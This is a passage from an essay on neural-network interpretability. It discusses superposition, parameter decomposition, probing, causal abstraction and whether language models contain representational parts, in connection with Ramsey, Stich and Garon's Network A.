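| Input | First association | Second association | Second weight | Fourth weight |
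|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| a2 | 0 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

If we split the weights by association, the network needs only one part for each input, whereas if we split them by connection, it needs both. The reverse is true if the inputs are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). So the best split depends on the inputs the network has to handle as well as on its weights. This seems right, because an ability is always an ability to deal with inputs of some kind.

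Requiring few parts per input still doesn't determine a unique decomposition. The parts (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 1) also add up to (0, 1, 0, 1), and each also handles one of a1 and a2 by itself. We could prefer the learned associations because their weights are smaller (the squares add up to 1 in each, compared with 2 in each of the alternatives), but then we would have to justify preferring small weights. We could also use more varied inputs to decide between them. On the input (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, the learned associations both contribute 0, while the alternatives contribute 1 and −1.

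### How many computations can share a network

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a much larger example than two abilities in four weights. Its network must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. The obvious design gives each pair its own unit, with a weight of 1 from each of the two features and a bias of −1. After the rectifier, the unit outputs 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise.

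Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random selection of features. A unit connected to A, B and C is active whenever any two of them are, so its activity is the same for A and B as for A and C. Other units are connected to A and B but not to C, so we can tell whether A and B are both active by averaging all the units connected to both. If there are a hundred of these and only two are also connected to C, the average is 1 when A and B are active and 0.02 when A and C are. The same units help to detect many other pairs. As with storage in superposition, this works only if few features are active at once.

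If the m input features are themselves in superposition, the layer needs roughly m^(2/3) units according to the abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper, or roughly √m according to one of its theorems, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both are far below the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights allows a linear decoder to recover the answer for every pair with little error. Nobody has trained such a layer to do anything, so this is another case in which we can read a result from a layer even though the network may not use that result.

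The same idea works for more than pairs. *Circuits in Superposition 2: Now with Less Wrong Math* describes how to pack T small networks, or circuits, into one large network. Each circuit has d units per layer and the large network has D, which is too few to give every circuit its own units. From the second layer on, each of the large network's weight matrices is a sum with one term for each circuit:

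W = Σ EₜwₜUₜ

Uₜ extracts circuit t's activity from the shared units, wₜ contains the circuit's own weights, and Eₜ spreads the result over the shared units of the next layer. If we knew the terms, we could remove one circuit by subtracting its term, as we did with one memory in the four-weight network.

The post corrects an earlier sketch's calculation of how errors build up over several layers. When a circuit is active, some of its signal leaks into inactive circuits that share its units. In the next layer, the weights of those inactive circuits turn the leak into noise, some of which returns to the active circuit. An inactive circuit's weights stay in the sum, so the noise depends on the total number of circuits and not just on how many are active. In the corrected design, each circuit uses a small set of units that overlaps as little as possible with the others, and the rectifier sets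 small disturbances in inactive circuits to zero.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of circuits that fit is then about

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

where z is the number active at once. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D, but here the number of circuits grows only with its square.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that no other design could do much better. The argument is easiest to see for a network that must be able to learn any of many tasks. For example, there are 40,320 ways to rearrange eight features, so a network that can learn any of them needs at least 40,320 different settings of its weights, which takes 16 bits. In general, computing m′ results takes at least about m′ log m′ bits, and a layer with n units can compute at most about n²/log n results. (The network that detects every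 pair can use fewer units because it has only one fixed task.) Allowing some errors doesn't remove the limit. So although a network can represent many more features than it has weights, it can't have many more independent abilities than weights.

Real networks may not come close to this limit. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a hand-built network of the corrected kind, with 1,000 units per layer and circuits that each used four units to rotate a two-dimensional vector. With one circuit active at a time, the formula gives a limit of 62,500 circuits. The network held 557, only about twice as many as would fit without sharing, and errors were already a serious problem. With one circuit active, all 557 did better than a trivial guess for the first two rotations, but with three active, at least one failed on the first rotation. When noise is strong enough to switch on units that should be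 off, those units produce more noise, which the paper compares to a seizure.

They suggest that language models can answer so many factual questions partly because their abilities aren't independent. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris might use one mechanism for everything that leads to the answer "Paris". They present this as speculation, but it matters to the dispute about beliefs because, if they are right, two facts that look separate to us could depend on a single ability.

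The four-weight network shows that abilities can share every weight and still be separate. The larger designs are less extreme, since each circuit uses only a small part of the network. Circuits in trained networks may be less confined. One of the post's authors found that circuits in toy networks with a single layer of computation were confined to a few units only when she added noise to the inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also reports dense circuits in a toy model of the problem about pairs. Furthermore, the designer of each hand-built network knew the terms of the sum before adding them, whereas for a trained network we have only the total.

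### Recovering the parts from the total

*Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to work backwards from the total. The first version, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced, looks for components that

- add up to the network's weights,
- are as few as possible for any one input, and
- are as simple as possible.

The second condition favoured the split by association. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list several practical problems with this version. Each component was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. The method also estimated each component's importance from the effect of tiny changes, which is often misleading.

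Bushnaq and colleagues' method splits each weight matrix into parts. Each part is a *rank-one* matrix, which responds to a single direction in the layer's input and produces a single direction in its output. For every input, a set of small helper networks assigns each part an importance g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any resulting change in the network's output. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 might be present, absent or anything in between. A second penalty keeps the importances low. The method can therefore treat parts as unnecessary for an input only if the output stays nearly the same however much of each we remove, in any combination.

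This condition helps answer the objection that having effects that cancel out is different from having no effect. For the input a1, the second association as a whole is idle in the sense that we can remove a half, a tenth or all of it without changing the output. We can't do this with any single weight that carries it.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks, including Elhage and colleagues' toy model with five features and two hidden units. The method had 20 parts available but used only five, each of which matched the weights for one feature almost perfectly. This was a relatively easy test because each feature in that network has its own weights, even though the features share units.

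A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 units. The inputs for the functions arrive along random directions, so the functions share the weights leading into the units. The method split these incoming weights into 100 parts, one per function, and each part used the same mixture of units as the original network did for that function. It split the outgoing weights into 50 parts, but many were active even for a single function, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as one large part.

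The older method split the same outgoing weights into about 100 parts, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was a mistake caused by a poor guess about how many components each input needs. They may well be right, since the new parts reproduce the original network more accurately. But they say they were originally unsure of the correct split, so the test doesn't compare the method with a known answer. Their method also split the outgoing weights into roughly one part per function when they set the penalty on importance too high, though the output was then less accurate.

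### A language model in ten thousand parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The new method makes two main changes. It searches for the combination of weakened parts that does the most damage, in addition to weakening unnecessary parts at random. It also adds a penalty for parts that are needed for many inputs.

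The four-weight network shows why the second change is useful. If we leave (0, 1, 0, 1) whole, the network again needs only one part for each input, so the older penalty gives us no reason to prefer the two associations. The new penalty adds log₂(1 + n) for each part an input needs, where n is the number of inputs that need that part. For a1 and a2, the average penalty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 if we leave the weights whole, log₂ 2 = 1 if we split them by association, and about 3.17 if we split them by connection.

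The method divided the language model into about 10,000 parts that were in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms for every input. But if their model did, the method could not have found such a small set without badly damaging the output. The low number is therefore some evidence that the abilities are separate.

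The strength of this evidence depends on how well the selected parts reproduce the model. The model's average prediction error, measured by a standard loss, was 2.71. It was 2.72 with all the parts at full strength and 2.95 with only those whose importance was above 0.1, a level the original model had reached after about 11 per cent of its training. So the selected parts account for much of what the model does but miss many of its finer abilities.

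The supposedly unnecessary parts could still affect the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 160 steps, the difference was 25, which means the predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. This is reasonable if the search combines thousands of tiny effects that would never reinforce each other in normal use. But we should then call these parts unnecessary for ordinary purposes rather than strictly inactive.

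Parameter decomposition had an important advantage over the dictionaries in the previous section: the number of parts it used depended much less on the number available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This figure is below 10,000 because they counted parts differently here.) Dictionaries trained to imitate the model's layers used nearly every extra item available. The difference comes from the condition that parts an input doesn't need may be present at any strength. If the method replaced one real part with many specialised copies, the unneeded copies could still be switched on and would distort the output. A stable number doesn't prove that the runs found the same parts, but it removes one reason to suspect that the list of parts mostly reflects how many were available.

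One of the clearest examples is the ability, common in language models, to attend to the token just before the current one. Researchers usually look for this ability in a single attention head, but Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts that produced it across several heads in the same layer. When they removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect. We can therefore remove this ability separately even though it has no location of its own.

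Some parts, though, seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activity pointed strongly along the part's direction and another when it pointed strongly against it. The parts that are easy to describe tend to have modest roles. One matters when the model reads the word "it" and another when it reads words such as "there" that often come before "is", and neither would normally be called a belief.

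### The same behaviour with a different organisation

Even a perfect decomposition might not give one part for each ability. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and co-authors, proposes that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one thing in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

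Two networks could draw exactly the same face in different ways. One might work out the shape of an eye once and draw it twice, while the other works out each eye separately, using some weights that also affect the mouth. We couldn't tell them apart from their drawings. But if we changed the weights for the left eye, the first network would draw both eyes differently, and the second would draw one eye and the mouth differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between observing and intervening, because two representations can agree on every observed output and still respond differently when we change something inside.

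If Kumar and co-authors are right, a good method might find several parts behind what we took to be one ability, or one part that serves two. This would show that we can't identify the network's parts from a list of the things it does well, not that it has no parts. That is a problem for anyone who expects to find a separate part for each sentence that a network gets right.

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks on its own. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance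 on its task fell severely.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models make sense individually, and finds nothing comparable in ordinary models.

So a network can do this kind of work with separable circuits. We can't infer that ordinary networks contain the same circuits in hidden form, because a model under such a severe restriction may have found a different solution. The OpenAI researchers tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse one together with "bridges", which translate between its activity and that of an existing ordinary model. If the translation works, the two models pass similar information from layer to layer, but their weights could still process it differently within each layer.

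### What follows for Network A

Ramsey, Stich and Garon taught Network A sixteen true-or-false answers, which take only 16 bits to record. The network has 68 weights, so there is enough room for separate abilities. The formula for packing circuits applies to very wide layers, so it doesn't help with Network A, which has only four hidden units.

The sentence codes tell us more. Because each has separate halves for the animal and the attribute, they satisfy

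"Dogs have fur" + "Cats have legs" = "Dogs have legs" + "Cats have fur".

Suppose we split the weights between the input and the hidden units into parts. Each part multiplies the input by some numbers and adds up the results, so its contributions must satisfy the same equation. If a part contributes nothing for three of these sentences, it contributes nothing for the fourth. No part of these weights can therefore work for "Dogs have fur" and be silent for the other three. It could respond only to dogs, or only to fur. (A hidden unit that is already almost fully on or off might hide a part's contribution to some sentences, so this doesn't completely rule out a part that matters for only one answer.)

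This supports Ramsey and colleagues' claim that no distinct part of the network represents a single proposition, but not the stronger conclusion that we can't ask what stored information the network used. Suppose a decomposition of Network A gave us one part for dogs and another for fur, and the network needed both to answer "Dogs have fur" but only the first to answer "Dogs have legs". There would then be a fact about what information it used for each answer, even though neither part was a belief.

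We could easily test this by training Network A again and decomposing it. We could also improve on the original comparison with Network B by training Network A further on "Fish have eggs", rather than training a second network from scratch, and seeing how many of its parts change. If only a few did, the new information would have a fairly definite place in the network. If nearly all of them did, Ramsey and colleagues would have much better evidence than they had in 1990.

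## Do the proposed parts explain behaviour and hold for new cases?

A network can have separate parts that don't represent anything. A spark plug is a separate part of an engine and has its own effects, but it isn't about anything. To show that a part of a network represents something, we would have to show that the network uses the part because of its content and that the part can be wrong. Our description of the part should also explain what the network does, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

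### Three conditions and how to test them

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from the kind of explanation people often give for a model's mistakes. Suppose that BERT, after some extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" to be a verb. This can be true only if something in BERT represents parts of speech. In Harding's account, a pattern of activity represents a property if

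- it carries information about the property (*information*),
- the model uses that information to perform its task (*use*), and
- it could misrepresent the property (*misrepresentation*).

Harding offers these as building blocks that many theories of representation share. She doesn't claim that they are a complete definition.

To test for information, researchers train a *probe*, a classifier that tries to read the property from the activity, and check it on sentences outside its training set. If Z is the property and h is the activity, the information is

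I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activity, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words are nouns, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits, because no probe's average loss can be lower than the remaining uncertainty.

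This condition is very easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the activity of a model like BERT contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. The model can't add information about the sentence's grammar, and it loses none if every sentence produces different activity. So a powerful enough probe could find parts of speech in the activity by doing the grammatical analysis itself.

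To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers change the model's activity so that probes predict the property with less certainty, then check whether the model gets worse in the way we would expect. We don't know how the later layers use the activity, so the change has to work for every probe that might plausibly resemble those layers. Harding suggests considering only linear probes that are no larger than they need to be, though she allows for exceptions.

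The change should also not alter the other contents that the same activity carries. Researchers can't check every other property, but they can train probes for the ones that matter to rival explanations and compare the change's effects with those of random changes of the same size.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with an input that the model gets wrong and change the model's activity until the probes output the true label. If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence about waltzes once its activity indicates a noun, it was probably misrepresenting the word.

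### A direction for singular subjects

An invented example shows how these tests fit together. A sentence that starts with "The man with the children" should continue with "is", not "are". Suppose a model has a layer with two units. Training a probe on short sentences, such as "The dog is" and "The dogs are", gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), along which singular subjects measure 1 and plural subjects −1. Training another probe gives the direction v = (−0.8, 0.6), along which the present tense measures 1 and the past tense −1.

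When the model reads "The man with the children" in a present-tense passage, the activity is u + v = (−0.2, 1.4). We can then remove or reverse the part along u:

| Change | Activity | Number | Tense | "is" | "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| remove number | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| reverse number | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | 1 | 1% | 99% |

Percentages like these would be good evidence that the model uses the direction to choose the verb. A drop in accuracy alone would not be enough. As Harding notes, crediting a referee, a model that switched to "was" would be less accurate without showing any uncertainty about number. In that case, we would probably have interfered with tense by mistake.

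We can't tell from the first set of sentences what to call the direction, because in sentences like "The dogs are" the subject is also the last noun before the verb. "The subject is singular" and "the last noun is singular" therefore fit the probe's training sentences equally well, and would fit the results of changing the activity on those sentences just as well. The two descriptions differ for "The man with the children", where the subject is singular and the last noun is plural. The measurement of 1 supports "the subject is singular".

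Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and its activity measures −1 along u. If the model writes "is" once we change its activity to measure 1 along u, then u passes the test for misrepresentation. But u could pass every test so far without having anything to do with subjects, if it simply made "is" more likely than "are".

One test is to use the direction in a different task. After "The man with the children hurt", the singular subject calls for "himself". If reversing the value measured along the direction makes the model write "themselves" instead, the direction affects more than the choice between two verbs.

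This is close to a criticism in Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, which is that Harding ties each representation to a single task. Having a map of Toronto should help to explain how I get from any point in the city to any other, not just how I make one journey. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it meets four conditions:

- It carries information about that thing.
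- The system can exploit this information.
- Doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt.
- The state has a causal role in the mechanism behind this behaviour.

Yetman leaves out misrepresentation. He argues that errors in a representation don't by themselves explain failures. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes a similar position, requiring accuracy and treating Harding's third condition as redundant for its purposes.

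Yetman is right that we can't identify errors in a representation from behaviour alone. But his examples don't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. The driver's map misrepresents the side streets, even if the driver never finds out.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can use *causal abstraction* to test whether several parts work together as an explanation requires, which testing one direction at a time doesn't show. They write a simple algorithm for the task, match its variables with parts of the network, and check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

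Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the same relation, sameness or difference, holds in both. Two circles and two squares call for "yes", and so do two pairs of mismatched shapes. Two circles and a mismatched pair call for "no". An obvious algorithm has three variables:

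- B₁: whether the first two objects are the same
- B₂: whether the last two objects are the same
- C: whether B₁ and B₂ agree

A small hand-built network, simplified from one of theirs, shows what a match looks like. Each object is 0 or 1, and the first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Later units output "yes" if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. We match B₁ with the first two units and B₂ with the other two. The first two units are both zero when the first two objects are the same.

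For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the four units are (0, 0, 0, 1). The sums are 0 and 1, so the answer is "no". We then run the network on an input that starts with (1, 0) and copy the values of its first two units, 1 and 0, into the original run. The units become (1, 0, 0, 1), both sums are 1, and the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm's answer changes in the same way if we switch B₁ from "same" to "different". Researchers call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*.

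In general, an algorithm fits a network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in some chosen set. L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues report that when researchers trained a network on this task, they couldn't match the algorithm's variables with groups of its units, but they did find a match after rotating the axes of a layer's activation space. Variables found this way can share all their units and still have separate effects, like the directions for number and tense.

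The method has trouble identifying misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but a second algorithm, in which B₁ means "the same, or this particular mismatched pair", fits the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the network has represented the pair correctly.

Geiger and colleagues accept that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we have a reason to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits less well. They suggest that simpler algorithms may be better for making predictions, or that a larger system may treat the network's answer as an error and tend to correct it.

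### When any network fits any algorithm

The second algorithm needed an extra clause to fit the network. We can also leave the algorithm alone and put the complications into the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any one-to-one mapping, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets these conditions:

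- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network's units can be divided up in an order that matches the order of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The mapping can work as a lookup table. Every input produces a different pattern of activity, so the table can list the values that the algorithm's variables should have for each pattern. An interchange intervention may require a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. The table can then assign that combination to any pattern that gives the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that such a pattern exists. The network and the algorithm now agree after every swap, but only because we built the algorithm into the table.

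Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that raises the same worry. One component, d₁, computes whether the first two objects are the same, and another, d₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing in the circuit compares the last two objects separately. But if we define B₂ as "d₁ and d₂ agree", B₂ is true exactly when the last two objects are the same. For example, if the first two objects are the same and the answer is "no", d₁ and d₂ disagree, so B₂ correctly indicates that the last two are different. This harmless-looking relabelling turns the circuit into the three-variable algorithm.

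Sutter and colleagues also tested how easy such mappings are to find. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs and measured how often it gave the answer the algorithm predicted after a swap. With only linear mappings, this accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier researchers had also found. With more flexible mappings, which were themselves neural networks, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it reached over 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

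They then tested the Pythia language models on a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict that Juana gets it. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. They also matched it, though less well, to the trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which had failed to learn the task.

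A network with random weights can't be using an algorithm for a task it can't do, so the mapping itself must have solved the task. Powerful probes have the same problem. Researchers turned to interventions partly because a probe might find information that the model doesn't use. But a flexible mapping can determine what each intervention changes in the network, so a successful intervention is no longer independent evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

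The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that training will find it. For another algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mappings were not powerful enough in this case.

### Which mappings are projectible?

One response is to allow only linear mappings, since the next layer can use linear information most directly. The results for the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested (410 million weights) also support this restriction. The most flexible mapping was nearly perfect before training started, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

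But allowing only linear mappings could make us miss real parts. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in an "onion" code, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. A linear mapping can't separate two positions that lie along the same line. The restriction isn't completely safe either, since linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of mapping case by case.

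The other response is to require a mapping to work on new inputs. In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on sentences with different names.

This is the same problem as Goodman's emeralds. The mapping fitted the sentences with the first set of names, much as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far, but it gave no basis for predicting what would happen in sentences with other names. The triviality theorem in effect proves that a description like "grue" is always available, so a perfect fit with past cases is not enough, even if those cases include interventions.

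We have reason to apply "green" to new cases because of its record of past use. Labels for a network's states have no such record, but the way the network processes its activity may provide a substitute.

A good example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers at first found they needed a non-linear probe to tell which squares held black discs and which held white ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe could tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

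From our point of view, "mine" is a little like "grue", because it means black on Black's turns and white on White's. But someone who started with "mine" and "yours" would have to define "black" in terms of whose turn it was. Suppose the value along one direction is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then has a value of 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, which averages to zero, so a linear probe for "black" finds nothing along that direction.

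Both pairs of words describe the board equally well. "Mine" describes the model's activity better because it picks out a single direction, and Nanda and colleagues changed the model's predictions by moving the activity along it. So we can choose between the two descriptions by asking which gives the simpler account of what the network does with a state, rather than which comes more naturally to us.

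This doesn't fully solve Goodman's problem, because a mapping that works for new names might still fail for new kinds of sentence, and we can never test every kind. But researchers can report the range of cases in which a description has held, which is more informative than a single accuracy score.

### Features on unfamiliar data

The labels people give to features raise the same difficulty. Yetman discusses an imaginary translation program that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has learned to translate "kitten" as "chaton". When it is first given "kitty", it finds the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt", which also occur in "kitten", and translates the word correctly. The program puts both words in the same group, which Yetman says is plausibly a learned representation of features of its input.

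We could label this group "words for young cats" or "words spelled like 'kitten'", and either label fits both words. But "kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the program will translate it as "chaton" too unless it has a better group for it. The spelling label is less interesting, but it predicts this mistake. One success on a new case, even an impressive one, may therefore not tell us which description to use for other cases.

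Templeton and colleagues used another language model to check their labels for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The second model read texts on which a feature was active and rated how well the label fitted them, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but it misses cases where the concept is present and the feature is inactive. The item for words beginning with S, which was inactive on "short", could therefore have got a perfect score. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

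In 2025, two groups tested whether dictionary items help to classify new data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built from dictionary items with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. They made the task harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data of a different kind from the training data, all conditions in which a good list of concepts ought to help. The dictionary-based probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

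Lewis Smith and other researchers at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe, which can use all of a layer's activity, was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. A probe that used only one dictionary item couldn't even fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 items did well on requests like those in its training data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds.

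These results count against the idea that the dictionaries contained an item for harmful intent. The twenty items covered the familiar cases but missed some of the new ones, so they look more like a list of examples than a description of what those examples have in common.

The model may still have such a part despite these results. The linear probe's success suggests that a direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, including new ones, and that the dictionary failed to isolate it. But this is evidence only that the model's activity contains the information. To show that the model uses the direction, researchers would have to change the activity along it and see, for example, whether the model refuses a different set of requests.

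### Representation or causal mediator?

Even if a direction passes all these tests, Krakauer and Ramsey would ask what we gain by calling it a representation. We could instead describe the direction u as a causal mediator, a state that singular subjects produce and that makes "is" more likely. This description seems to predict the same percentages without mentioning content. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence for representation, one that depends, for example, on how higher-level computations use the state.

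If the direction affects only the choice between "is" and "are", I think they are right that "represents a singular subject" would add nothing to a list of one cause and one effect. But suppose it also affects the choice between "himself" and "themselves", and whether the model later refers to the subject as "he" or "they". A causal description could list these effects one by one, but the description in terms of content gives a single rule for them and lets us make predictions about tasks that nobody has yet added to the list. We can also use it to decide which outputs to count as mistakes and what change should correct them.

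Yetman makes a similar argument with an example from Shea. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. If we describe only its muscles and nerves, we need a different explanation for each route, but we can explain them all in the same way by saying that it represents where the feeder is and has the goal of getting there. Yetman adds that unity isn't enough, since "what happens, happens" is a unified account of everything.

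A defender of causal mediators could also use a general term and say that u mediates "singular-appropriate" behaviour. But it would be hard to specify this behaviour without mentioning singular subjects, and then the disagreement would be mostly about words. It is about more than words when the two descriptions lead us to expect different results on a task we haven't tried.

Sprevak and Fallon report that Kenneth Aizawa defends representations in a different way. He argues that neuroscientists can use *abduction* as well as correlations between neurons and stimuli. Abduction here means positing unobserved states because they would best explain what an animal does. Scientists routinely reason this way, and it would be odd to forbid it only for representations.

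Yetman argues that language models have representations by contrasting the models with look-up tables, which store an answer for each input and can't deal with new ones. Othello-GPT made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time after researchers had removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data. In another study, a language model saw 60 examples that paired colour names with numerical codes, and then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. It scored 36 per cent when the researchers rotated all the codes, which kept the relations between colours but changed every individual pairing, and only 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairings at random. A model that had memorised the usual codes should have done much worse after the rotation.

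This is good evidence that the network isn't a simple look-up table but, like Poldrack's argument about a table of images, it doesn't show that the network has representational parts. Yetman himself warns against reading representations directly off behaviour. His example is a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might have a map, try every possible road, or follow a rule, such as taking every second right turn, that happens to lead to the school. If we know only that she arrived, we can't tell how she got there.

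Abduction is most useful when we can't look inside, as is usually the case with animals. With a neural network, we can record and change every unit, so an argument from behaviour should be only the start of the investigation. We could test Maha by altering the map and seeing whether she gets lost. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello-GPT. They changed the activity for one disc from "mine" to "yours" and checked whether the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.
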